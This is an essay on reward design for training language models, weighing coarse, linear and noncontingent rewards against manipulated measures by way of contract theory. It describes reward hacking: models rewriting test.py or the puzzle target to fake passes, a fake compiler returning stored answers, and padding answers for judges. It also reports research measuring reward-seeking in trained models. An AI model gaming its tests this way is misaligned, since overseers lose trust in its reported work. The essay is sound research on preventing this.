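# Coarse and noncontingent rewards as a defence against manipulated measures

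## Measures, rewards and manipulation: the terms of the problem

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by letting it act, giving each attempt a number called the reward, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Designers usually compute the reward from something they can measure, such as a test result, because they cannot directly measure what they want. The model can then earn reward by doing the work better or by distorting the measurement. One family of defences keeps the measurement but changes how the reward depends on it. A coarse reward distinguishes only a few grades of behaviour, or arrives only when a task is over. A noncontingent reward does not depend on the measurement at all. Employers have long used both kinds of reward (a bonus for reaching a target is coarse, a fixed salary is noncontingent). Economists have a developed theory of when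 each makes sense, but it is less clear how much of that theory applies to a trained model.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment small enough to show every part of the problem. A language model receives a few source numbers and must reach a target by arithmetic, using each number exactly once. It works with solution.py, which states the puzzle and leaves a blank for the answer, and test.py, which checks the answer. The model receives a reward of 1 when test.py returns True and 0 otherwise, plus a basic reward for formatting. But it can edit both files, so instead of solving the puzzle it can change the target to a number it already knows how to reach, or rewrite the check so that it always returns True. The researchers separately computed whether the answer solved the original puzzle, and did not use that result in training.

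True value is what the designer wants from a piece of behaviour, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here it is a solution to the original puzzle. The measure is the observable signal that stands in for true value, here the output of test.py. The reward is the number that the learner gets, computed from the measure. The difference between measure and reward is easier to see with a hundred tests than with a single True or False. The measure is then the number of tests passed, and the designer still has to decide whether to give a hundredth of a point for each, a full point for seventy or more, or the same reward for any result. Training shapes a learned policy, which is a rule for choosing actions or text. Manipulation is raising the measure in ways that do not raise true value.

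Khalifa and colleagues chose arithmetic because its true value is easy to compute exactly, which is not the case for most work. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), on rewards for coding models, treats tests, scoring rubrics and learned judges as proxies for what the user intended. People often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample shows what they left out, so even a careful test suite covers only part of what they expect.

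### Score inflation and false passes

Manipulations differ in how far they can move the measure, and this matters a great deal for coarse rewards. Score inflation raises the score by a limited amount. For example, a model can gain some points without improving its work by padding its answers for a judge that scores long answers higher. The Qwen Team found that judges that only read source code are vulnerable to this. A false pass makes a checker accept work that the model has not done. Examples include rewriting test.py and the "C compiler" in *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, which compiled nothing and returned stored answers to the public tests.

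The type of checker affects which manipulations are possible. A verifier is a program or model that returns pass or fail. A reward model is a trained model that gives each response a continuous score, so small changes to a response can raise its score. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that many popular reward models assign different scores to equally good responses, so training can optimise for differences that don't reflect quality. A verifier removes most of these small differences, but a response that fools it still receives full reward, and training then reinforces the wrong behaviour.

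### Level, power and resolution

Having settled on a measure, the designer still has to choose the reward's average level, its power and its resolution. Wage contracts show the first two cleanly. Gibbons (1996), in *Incentives and Careers in Organizations*, a survey of the economics of pay, writes a linear contract as

w = s + b·y

where w is the wage, y is output, s is the salary and b is the bonus rate. The salary sets the level of pay. The slope b is the power of the incentive: how much the reward changes when the measure changes by one unit. In the model that Gibbons sets out, a worker chooses an amount of effort a, at a private cost c(a), and stops where one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns, which is where c′(a) = b. The salary has dropped out. Raising s makes the worker richer and has no effect on effort, and a constant wage (b = 0) gives no incentive however generous it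 is.

Resolution is how finely the reward distinguishes one piece of behaviour from another. It can be low because the reward has few levels, as with pass and fail, or because it is given infrequently. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a language model for mathematics, describes both a single reward at the end of each solution and a separate reward after each reasoning step. With the single reward, solutions with equally scored results earn the same, whatever steps they took. Step-by-step rewards give the learner more information about where it went wrong, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, points out that each added signal is also something new for the learner to exploit.

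The table shows the extra reward that each manipulation earns under three rules applied to the same measure, which runs from 0 to 100. Under the step rule, the reward jumps at a cutoff of 70.

| Reward rule | Inflation from 40 to 45 | Inflation from 67 to 72 | False pass, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: measure ÷ 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Step: 1 at 70 or above, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
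| Flat: always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the step rule, inflating a score by five points usually earns nothing, but just below the cutoff it earns twenty times what it would under the linear rule. The false pass earns the full point under both rules, because it clears any cutoff the designer might set. Only the flat rule gives no extra reward for the false pass, but it also gives none for an honest improvement from 40 to 90.

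A designer can also keep the reward linear but make it less steep. Paying 0.4 plus 0.002 for each point cuts the slope to a fifth, so five points of inflation earn 0.01 anywhere on the scale and the false pass earns 0.2. Lower power reduces the payment for manipulation and for honest work in the same proportion, whereas lower resolution removes the payment for most changes in the measure and concentrates it at the cutoff.

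### Principals, agents and incomplete contracts

Economists study such pay rules as part of the principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, hires another, the agent, who has their own interests. The principal cannot watch everything the agent does, or cannot specify everything that matters in a contract, and so bases pay on what is observable. The agent then responds to how they are paid.

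Gibbons separates a worker's total contribution to the firm from the worker's measured performance, which is the same distinction as the one between true value and measure. In one of his examples, division managers at Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, and they delivered steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at some cost to the firm. In another, Sears paid its auto-repair mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised, and the mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs.

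Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this analysis to AI. They start with the complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent perfectly, but people can hardly ever write one. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

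Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for errors in reward functions. Neither the parties to a contract nor the designer of a reward can foresee every contingency. Drafting contracts and engineering rewards both cost money. Courts cannot enforce terms that nobody can verify, and designers cannot deploy a reward that no known technique can implement. Parties sometimes leave a gap deliberately because they expect to renegotiate when they know more, much as a designer may plan to revise a reward after seeing what it produces. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a misspecified reward is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should look for the best reward available given the errors they cannot remove.

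That conclusion is why level, power and resolution are worth studying, since nobody would need to weaken the incentive if the contract were complete. An incomplete reward could still be harmless if it were unhackable, meaning that raising its expected value could never lower expected true value, but nothing in the history of contracts suggests that this is easy to achieve.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves stress that the comparison has a limit. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract never mentions vases, because law, reputation and conscience supply the missing term. A robot trained on the same reward in a room without vases has nothing to supply that term.

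### How training uses the reward

An employee can read the contract. A language model normally meets its reward rule only through the changes that training makes to its parameters, and the details of those changes affect what level, power and resolution do. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a procedure called group relative policy optimization, which Khalifa and colleagues also used. For each prompt the current policy samples a group of responses (64 in DeepSeekMath's own training run). A verifier or reward model scores them. Each response i, with reward rᵢ, then gets an advantage:

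Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation)

The update makes responses with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change the model.

Suppose four responses to one prompt score 20, 40, 60 and 100 on the measure, and the 100 is a false pass. Under the linear rule, their advantages are about −1.18, −0.51, 0.17 and 1.52. Under the step rule, the first three each get −0.58 and the false pass gets 1.73. In this example, the coarse reward reinforces the false pass slightly more strongly and no longer separates the response at 60 from the one at 20. However, it removes the effect of a small inflation in score. If the 60 was really a 55 with five points of padding, the padding raised that response's advantage from 0.04 to 0.17 under the linear rule but did not change it under the step rule.

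Under the flat rule, every reward equals the mean, so the rewards don't move the policy. (The formula gives zero divided by zero, but in practice a small constant in the denominator makes the advantage zero.) The update depends on the spread of rewards within a group, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains, so a group with uniform scores contributes nothing to it, however many of its responses were wrong. But noncontingent rewards can also be random, and random rewards vary within a group and still move the policy.

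Adding 10 to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, just as the salary dropped out of the worker's decision. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, dividing every reward by 10 leaves them unchanged too. So, unlike in the wage contract, a designer cannot lower the power of a reward by shrinking it. The designer has to lower it another way, for instance by omitting the division or mixing in a second reward that varies for other reasons.

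The timing of rewards affects how credit is distributed across tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds its text. When reward arrives only at the end, every token in the response receives the same advantage, regardless of what it contributed, as *FIPO* (2026) notes. If a response reasons well for a page and then overrides the test, the reasoning and the override get the same credit. With rewards after each step, *DeepSeekMath* gives a token the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that follow it, so credit varies along the response.

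Designers usually also subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a text's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over text the policy produces. *DeepSeekMath* describes the KL penalty as the standard protection against over-optimising a reward model, and sets β at 0.04.

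The KL penalty can be too small to deter manipulation. Suppose the reference model would produce a particular false pass once in a million attempts. A policy that always produced it would have a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, so at β = 0.04 the penalty would be about 0.55. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, without rescaling, that is less than the gain from turning a certain 0 into a certain 1. The protection also weakens if the reference changes. In the iterative version of the procedure, *DeepSeekMath* replaces the reference with the current policy at the start of each round, so drift from one round carries no penalty in the next.

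### Where the comparison with an employee breaks

Contract theory assumes an agent who wants the pay. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield keep a version of this assumption. They say that an AI system has no interests until its designer gives it some, but that a conflict of interest follows once its reward function differs from what people value. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that a system with a reward function does not necessarily pursue reward. In policy-gradient training, which includes the procedure above, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets reward for putting trash in a can, training strengthens its trash-handling. The robot need not come to care about the reward, and it has no particular reason to seize the button that delivers it, because training has never strengthened button-seizing.

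The argument seems right about what reward does mechanically but weaker as a forecast about language models. Turner notes that he had not analysed training that starts from a pretrained model. Pretraining text includes discussion of rewards and graders, so the model may already have thoughts about them that further training could strengthen.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, tests directly for reward-seeking. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes in the style its supposed grader prefers, the model is acting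 on its beliefs about what earns reward. Across checkpoints of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training, the copies tended to follow their supposed graders more as training went on, while their sensitivity to the other authorities stayed comparatively flat.

This is good evidence that a policy can become more like an employee as training goes on, though it comes from one run and mostly from harmless questions of coding style. Two honesty tests pointed the same way. The result doesn't refute Turner, because the definition of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues use also covers a model that pleases its grader to serve another goal. They also distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model may hack its reward by marking every difficult test to be skipped out of narrow habit, without reasoning about a grader.

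This difference affects what a flat reward can do. A fixed salary removes a scheming employee's motive for faking results, but a constant reward leaves a policy's habit of skipping tests unchanged, because nothing in the reward discourages it. A policy that reasons about graders is a third case, because it may act on a reward rule that it believes is in force, whether or not it is.

The cost of manipulation in economic models does not carry over well to a policy either. It covers a dishonest employee's effort, risk of dismissal and possible guilt, none of which applies to a policy. The nearest substitute is that manipulation may be rare among the policy's samples, since training can only strengthen what the policy samples. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, and two learned to manipulate the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on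 about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. Most of the six learned to cheat during the reinforcement learning that followed, although the reward rule had not changed. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended with a cheating rate above 96%.

Rarity gives less protection each time a manipulation is rewarded, because the reward makes the policy's next one more likely. An employee's second fraud, by contrast, may be as risky as the first. Large training runs also sample so many responses that even rare ones can appear. DeepSeekMath had about 144,000 training questions, and one full pass at 64 responses each would produce a one-in-a-million response about nine times on average.

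The KL penalty discourages manipulation somewhat, as described above. So does the reward that the policy gives up by not working honestly. A model that solves 90% of its puzzles gains only 0.1 on average from a guaranteed false pass, while one that solves 10% gains 0.9. The teacher model behind the fine-tuning examples fits this pattern, since it sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct solution. But Khalifa and colleagues also saw models abandon correct solutions to cheat, so forgone reward does not reliably deter cheating. In many economic models, each further unit of manipulation costs the agent more than the last, which limits the total, but overriding test.py takes the same few lines whether the puzzle is easy or impossible.

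## The case for rewards that follow the measure closely

Much of contract theory supports tying pay closely to performance. If a measure carries information about what an agent did, pay should depend on it, and a linear relationship is often the safest. Economists who hold this view know that agents game their measures, but they argue that much of the gaming comes from jumps and flat stretches in the reward, and that a reward that rises evenly removes the motive for that gaming. Training gives a separate reason to follow the measure, since a policy can only learn from differences in reward.

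### When a signal belongs in the contract

The starting point is the informativeness principle, which Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved for a principal who already pays an agent according to an outcome x and is considering a second signal, y. Adding y can make both parties better off if, and only if, it carries information about the agent's action beyond what x reveals. Noise does not disqualify it. Even a very noisy signal has some value, provided it costs nothing to collect and use. Formally, y is worthless only when the joint probability of the two signals, given an action a, splits into two factors:

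f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

Then, for any given x, the action has no further effect on y. Holmström's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If the machine can also fail because of a component outside his control, the owner can write a better contract by finding out which component failed and paying him more for the same running time when the failure was not his fault.

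Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, explains the result with an agent who chooses between high and low effort. The best contract s(x) then satisfies

1 / u′(s(x)) = λ + μ · [1 − f_L(x) / f_H(x)]

Here u′ is the agent's marginal utility of money, λ and μ are positive constants, and f_L(x) and f_H(x) are the probabilities of the outcome under low and high effort. The left side rises with pay, so the agent earns more when the outcome is stronger evidence of high effort. Suppose a hard worker passes an inspection 90% of the time and a slacker 60% of the time. The bracket is about +0.33 for a pass and −3 for a failure, so the contract's penalty for failure is much larger than its reward for success.

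The principle does not require a reward to follow every difference in the measure. If a householder's precautions affect the chance of a burglary but not the size of the loss, the best insurance policy has a fixed deductible and covers everything above it, because the size of the loss carries no information about precautions. By the same logic, a reward should ignore the score differences that *Discretizing Reward Models* found between equally good responses.

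The result depends on several assumptions. The agent is averse to risk (otherwise the principal could sell him the whole outcome for a fixed fee and stop monitoring him). The signal is free. The principal can choose a contract of any shape, and Holmström notes that an informative signal may not help a principal who has limited herself to linear or step contracts. Most importantly, both parties know f, the probability of every signal given every action.

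This last assumption is the hardest to keep when manipulation is possible. Suppose slackers in the inspection example learn to fake a pass every time. The ratio for a pass becomes 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11, and the bracket falls to −0.11, so a pass is now slight evidence of slacking. A principal who knew this would stop rewarding passes, but one who didn't would keep paying for them. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* reports that economists regard the principle as the most robust result in the theory of hidden action. The principle is robust to noise in a signal, but it gives no protection when the agent finds a new way to produce the signal.

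### An agent who watches the score

The informativeness principle is a guide to what a contract should include, but it doesn't imply that pay should rise in a straight line with the measure. It can even lead to extreme cutoffs. Holmström's lecture describes a case that the economist James Mirrlees analysed, in which output equals effort plus normally distributed noise. The principal can come as close as she likes to the ideal outcome by paying a fixed wage above some very low cutoff and imposing a very harsh punishment below it. The scheme works because output that low is overwhelming evidence of slacking. Holmström calls this solution extremely unrealistic and attributes the problem to the agent's lack of options. The agent sets his effort once, learns nothing along the way and controls only the average of his output.

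Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, gave the agent a wider choice of actions. A salesperson who earns a $1,000 bonus for reaching 100 sales in a month illustrates the problem they had in mind. With a day left, one more sale is worth $1,000 to her if she has made 99, but nothing if she has made 60. Further sales are also worth nothing once she has reached 100. In either of the last two cases, she does better by holding customers back until next month. A commission of $10 a sale gives her the same incentive every day, whatever her total.

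They prove this with a model in which the agent either makes a sale or does not in each period, and chooses his effort knowing everything that has happened so far. The principal pays him at the end and may base the payment on the whole history. Holmström and Milgrom assume that effort costs the agent money and that he has exponential utility, which means that his attitude to risk does not change as he gets richer. His past earnings therefore do not affect his next decision, and he faces the same problem in every period. The best contract for one period is a base payment plus a bonus for a sale. Adding up the periods gives a fixed sum plus a constant amount per sale, which is a linear contract.

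The best slope in the continuous version of the model is

α* = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

where r is the agent's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the noise and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. A slope of 1 gives the agent the full value of each extra unit of output. The only reason to go lower is that steeper pay exposes the agent to more risk, for which the principal has to compensate him. Standard training maximises average reward and so has no counterpart to r. Taken literally, the formula would then set the slope at 1, with noisy rewards costing the designer extra samples and no risk premium.

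The model supports a reward that is linear in the total, but it does not require frequent payment. The principal can ignore when each sale occurred, and Holmström and Milgrom stress that an optimal contract need not use all the available information. A single reward at the end of a task, proportional to the total, would meet their conditions. This matters for language models because rewarding every step gives a policy more signals to exploit.

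How far the salesperson's problem applies here depends on whether the policy can see its score as it works. A coding model that runs the tests repeatedly can see its score, but a model that answers a question in one go can't. If the reward depends on passing at least 70 tests, training could strengthen a habit of writing special cases for the last two whenever the model has passed 68. A linear reward would not favour that trick at 68 over any other count.

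Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust contracting with additive noise*, examined the idea that linear contracts are reliable because they give the same incentive at every point. In their model, the agent sees a random shock to output before he chooses his effort. They show that this kind of setting can justify linear contracts for a principal who only wants profit.

### Options the principal does not know about

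Holmström and Milgrom assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) drops that assumption, so its result is the most relevant of these to a designer who cannot list a policy's possible behaviours. In Carroll's model, the principal knows a few of the agent's possible actions. There may be any number of others, and she has no idea how likely they are, so she judges each contract by the worst result it could give her. Both sides are risk-neutral, and pay cannot be negative.

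Suppose the agent has one known action, which produces 900 at a cost to him of 100. A contract that gives him a third of output then leaves him with 200, so he will take an unknown action only if it gives him at least 200. Since the principal keeps two dollars for every dollar she pays him, she is sure of at least 400. In general, if the agent's share is α and his best known action is worth V to him, she is guaranteed at least

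((1 − α) / α) · V

Suppose the contract instead pays 300 for any output of 450 or more and nothing below that. The known action again leaves the agent with 200. But if he turns out to have a free way of producing exactly 450, he will take it, earning 300 and leaving the principal with 150. Under the one-third share, the free action would pay him only 150, so he would stay with the action that produces 900.

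Carroll proved that no single contract gives a better guarantee than the best linear one. The principal knows only a minimum for the agent's payoff, and a fixed ratio between the agent's payoff and her own is the most reliable way to turn that into a minimum for herself. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, later showed that she can do strictly better by choosing at random between linear contracts, if she believes that randomising protects her against the worst case. This weakens the case for one particular slope, but the contracts are still linear.

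A more serious limit for AI is that output in Carroll's model is the principal's true value, so the guarantee covers unknown ways of producing output but not unknown ways of faking it. Suppose she pays on a measure instead, and one of the unknown actions brings the measure to 900 at no cost to the agent while producing nothing. The agent takes that action and collects 300, which the principal loses.

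### Targets, lies and gambles

*Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) advises companies to use straight-line rewards. It describes a typical executive bonus that starts with a lump sum at about 80% of a budget target, rises with performance and stops rising at about 120%. Managers just short of the 80% hurdle move future revenue into the current year. One maker of heavy equipment shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales in time, then finished assembling them there at great expense. Managers with no hope of reaching the hurdle move future costs into the current year, because they have no bonus to lose and next year's becomes easier to earn. Managers near the cap also hold results back.

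Jensen thinks targets do as much damage before the work begins. A manager whose bonus depends on meeting a target wants a low one, and so understates what is possible. At a large beverage company, a regional sales executive predicted such low demand that the region ran out of the company's main product during a holiday season. Under a straight-line bonus, the same results earn the same pay whatever the target, so the manager has nothing to gain from a false forecast. Jensen would keep using budgets for planning but not for deciding pay and promotion.

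He also objects to smooth curves. In his example the bonus is $10,000 at 80% of the target, $12,000 at 100% and $20,000 at 120%. A manager who meets the target every year gets $12,000 a year, but could average $15,000 by moving business between years to alternate between 80% and 120%. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) studies the general problem, in which the agent can add noise to his output without changing its average. Under a step rule with a cutoff of 70, an agent who is sure of 60 earns nothing. An even gamble between 50 and 70 gives him half a point on average, though the expected measure is still 60. To deter such gambles, the principal must avoid rewards that curve upwards or jump. If the agent is neutral towards risk and pay has a floor, the best contract is linear.

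Jensen supports his claims mostly with company cases, and says he knows of no good overall estimate of how much harm gaming does. He also quotes evidence against his view, a review by Edwin Locke that counts more than 500 studies of goal-setting, about 90% of them with positive results. Jensen replies that such studies almost never measure gaming, and guesses that its harm usually outweighs the benefits of the goals. His guess is reasonable, but the size of the effect has to be estimated from field and laboratory studies of behaviour near targets.

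Only part of this applies to a learned policy. A policy does not normally negotiate its cutoff, so it has no forecast to falsify. When training rewards each attempt separately, it also gains nothing by saving good results for the next one. The incentive just below the cutoff still applies, and so does the incentive to gamble, because training on average reward favours any gamble that raises the average.

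### Graded rewards and the speed of learning

Contract theory deals with how an agent who understands the reward will act. Training also has to find good behaviour in the first place, and a reward that follows the measure closely helps with that too. Suppose four attempts at a hard coding task pass 5, 10, 20 and 30 tests out of 100. With a cutoff of 70, all four get zero and the policy learns nothing from them. A linear reward gives them advantages of about −1.17, −0.65, 0.39 and 1.43, which pushes the policy towards the attempts that passed more tests.

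Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, made a related point about reward models. Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks a better response above a worse one. Razin and colleagues showed that a model can rank responses correctly and still teach slowly, because it gives almost the same score to everything the current policy produces. An equation from Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, shows why. In a simplified policy that treats each output separately, the score that determines an output's probability (its logit) changes at the rate

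π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. If a reward model scores four responses at 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, then r(y) − V is tiny for all of them and the policy hardly moves, even if the order is perfect.

This supports spreading rewards out, but that does not require many reward levels. If a policy's scores are spread evenly between 40 and 100, a step at 70 gives half the responses a reward of 1 and half a reward of 0. The variance is then 0.25, the highest possible on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with only 0.03 under the linear rule. The linear rule spreads rewards more when nearly every response falls on the same side of the cutoff. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as group relative policy optimization does, also magnifies small differences within a group, along with any noise in the scores.

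### Which errors in a reward matter

Shang and colleagues argue that many flaws in a reward do no harm, which partly answers a designer's worry about following a flawed measure closely. They compare the reward used in training with a ground truth reward, which represents true value, and sort the differences by their effect on how quickly the ground truth reward rises.

Two kinds of error are benign. The first gives an output the wrong score, but one that is still below the policy's initial average. Training generally makes such outputs less likely, so the exact score hardly matters unless the output was really the best one. The second affects outputs that the policy almost never produces, which have little influence on training even if their rewards are badly wrong, because the rate above is proportional to π(y).

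The second result offers little reassurance about rare false passes in long training runs, because the starting probability that the proof allows shrinks exponentially with training time. If an error is as large as the reward scale permits, output features have length 1, and the final policy may shift by no more than 1%, the proof covers errors with a starting probability of up to about one in 2.2 million for one unit of training time, and one in 49 billion for two. The bound may be far stricter than necessary, but it fits the earlier observation that rarity gives less protection the longer training rewards a manipulation.

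Other errors are beneficial. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.001, a mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 0.1, and every other output has a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82, so by the equation above the mediocre output's logit initially grows about 89 times as fast as the best output's. The policy soon produces the mediocre output almost every time, the best output becomes rarer than it was at the start, and progress stalls. Wrongly giving the mediocre output a reward of −1 avoids this, and the policy learns to produce the best output without first settling on the mediocre one.

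Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough. The proof assumes that learning about one output has no direct effect on the others. When the mediocre and best outputs share features, as a half-finished program and a finished one might, learning the first can help in learning the second, and the delay need not happen.

One familiar harmful error is that a bad output scores higher than the best one, and training moves towards it. Shang and colleagues describe a less obvious error, in which a bad output gets a middling score. This output scores too low to become the policy's final choice, but it can still delay learning in the same way as the mediocre output above.

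They tested the classification on reward models by training four small language models with 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as the ground truth. A version of ranking accuracy that ignored mistakes likely to be benign usually predicted the improvement in ground truth reward better than the standard version. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so designers cannot yet use the theory to decide which reward model to trust.

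Their other experiment tested resolution directly, and the results partly go against the case for graded rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. The graded reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the all-or-nothing reward gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When the model started out much better at one constraint than the other, the graded reward could lead it to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the model was about equally likely to satisfy either constraint at the start, both rewards tended to work well. There were exceptions, including cases where only the graded reward succeeded.

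Shang and colleagues also cite work by Sun and colleagues on tasks that the initial policy almost never completes. On those tasks, giving partial credit at first and switching to all-or-nothing rewards later worked better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout. Graded rewards therefore seem most useful when complete success is too rare to learn from. They seem riskier when partial success is easy and complete success is merely uncommon.

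### Paying for every point of inflation

Jensen concedes that under his straight-line pay plan a dishonest manager still gains by overstating results, because pay still rises with the measure. He sees no remedy except good controls and heavy penalties. In his lecture, Holmström models the same problem by treating measured output as the sum of useful effort and manipulation, where only the effort has value to the principal. If the two are equally hard for the agent, he does equal amounts of each at any positive slope, and half of the measured output the principal pays for is worthless.

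For a learned policy, the split can be much worse than even. In the equation from Shang and colleagues, two behaviours that add the same number of points are reinforced in proportion to how often the policy already produces them. If padding appears in one response in ten, and a real improvement worth the same five points appears in one in a thousand, a linear reward initially reinforces the padding a hundred times as strongly.

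## The case for coarse rewards

Inflating a measure slightly always raises a linear reward but usually leaves a coarse one unchanged. Supporters of coarse rewards argue that they also help when nobody is inflating the measure. Most prompts have many equally good answers. When a reward model scores those answers differently, the differences come from noise or bias, and training reinforces the bias as if it were quality.

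### Small differences between equally good responses

Suppose a reward model scores four equally good responses to one prompt at 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.93. The mean is 0.91 and the standard deviation is about 0.012. Group relative policy optimization divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, so the advantages are about −0.82, 0, −0.82 and 1.63. Under pass/fail rewards, the only correct response in a group of four would have an advantage of 1.73, so training pushes the policy almost as hard towards the response at 0.93, which is no better than the other three. If a coarser scale gave all four responses the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the noise in the scores.

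Purely random errors in a reward model would do limited harm, since most would cancel out over thousands of prompts. But *Discretizing Reward Models*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, treats the errors as something a policy can learn. Reward models are trained on people's preferences, which include biases as well as judgements of quality. If a reward model consistently scores one style of writing slightly higher, a policy can learn to write in that style, which may be easier than learning to do the task.

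The researchers illustrate the problem with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Any of that year's singles or doubles champions is a correct answer. Skywork V1, a leading reward model, gives Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles. Jack Sock, who did not win a title that year, gets −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score. The two winners of the women's doubles get −8.2 and −1.7, although they won the same title.

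Razin and colleagues found that a policy learns faster when the reward model's scores are spread out, but that spread is useful when it separates better responses from worse ones. Score differences among equally good responses also change the policy, in a direction unrelated to true value.

### What a well-placed cutoff can do

The usual tests of ranking accuracy barely measure how a reward model scores equally good responses. The best models match human preferences 94% of the time on one such test, RewardBench, and 84% on another, RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 includes Ties, a set of prompts that each have several correct answers, but Ties contributes only a sixteenth of the overall score.

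*Discretizing Reward Models* therefore separates two properties. Let r be the score, and let ε be a tolerance, so that score differences of ε or less count as ties. Then

discriminative ability = P( r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that a is better than b )

specificity = P( |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good )

Discriminative ability is how well a reward model detects real differences, and specificity is how well it avoids detecting false ones. The researchers call a lack of specificity oversensitivity.

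They show that the first property does not bring the second, using a model in which responses fall into classes of equal true value. If u is a response's class (say 0 for bad and 1 for good), its score is

r = s·u + d + η

where s is the gap between the average scores of neighbouring classes, d is a constant and η is an error smaller than s/2 in either direction. Suppose bad responses average 0.4 and good ones 0.8. The gap is 0.4, so errors stay below 0.2, and bad responses score between 0.2 and 0.6 while good ones score between 0.6 and 1. Every good response outscores every bad one, so the reward model would do perfectly on a standard benchmark. But two good responses can still differ by almost 0.4, and a policy can gain that much by learning whatever produces the error.

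A tolerance helps only up to a point, because it hides real differences as well as false ones. If the errors are uniformly distributed and ε is measured in units of s, the discriminative ability between neighbouring classes is 1 − ε²/2 and the specificity is ε(2 − ε). Their average is highest at ε = 2/3, where it equals 5/6. With no tolerance it is 1/2, since two continuous scores almost never tie. A cutoff halfway between the two class averages, at 0.6 in the example, does better than any tolerance. It gives every bad response 0 and every good response 1, so discriminative ability and specificity both equal 1.

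The comparison is too favourable to the cutoff, because nobody could place it at the midpoint without already knowing how the good and bad responses score. Under the same theory, a cutoff at a distance x from a class average, again in units of s, separates a share 1/2 − 2x² of the pairs within that class, for x up to 1/2. Moving the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.7 would separate 37.5% of pairs of good responses, and moving it to 0.8 would separate half of them. A coarse reward can therefore magnify the errors it is meant to remove, because the responses in each of those pairs would differ by a full level, however small the original difference in score.

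The result also depends on the limit on errors. If errors follow a normal distribution, some bad responses will outscore some good ones and no cutoff is perfect. Suppose the gap between classes is twice the standard deviation of the errors. With zero tolerance, the raw score puts a good response above a bad one 92% of the time but never treats equally good responses as equal. The midpoint cutoff does so only 71% of the time, but gives equally good responses the same reward 73% of the time. The researchers proved that the average of these two rates is higher with the cutoff at every tolerance below s, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as the reward model becomes more accurate. However, the average weights both rates equally, and a designer might care more about missing a real improvement than about rewarding a false one.

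The theory's limit on errors means it covers score inflation but not false passes. Inflation of less than half the gap counts as an error, and the midpoint cutoff removes its reward. A false pass raises a bad response's score by much more than that.

### Grouping scores when the classes are unknown

In practice the designer has only the scores. *Discretizing Reward Models* presents an algorithm, reward clustering, that estimates which scores are too close to treat as different. It works on any neural reward model without further training.

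The algorithm first estimates how uncertain each score is. It runs the reward model four times on each response with dropout, a technique that switches off a random fraction of the network, here 2%, on each run. The spread of the four results gives a standard deviation σ for that response. The algorithm then treats the scores as normally distributed and calculates, for each pair of responses to a prompt, the probability that they differ by less than a chosen amount Δ:

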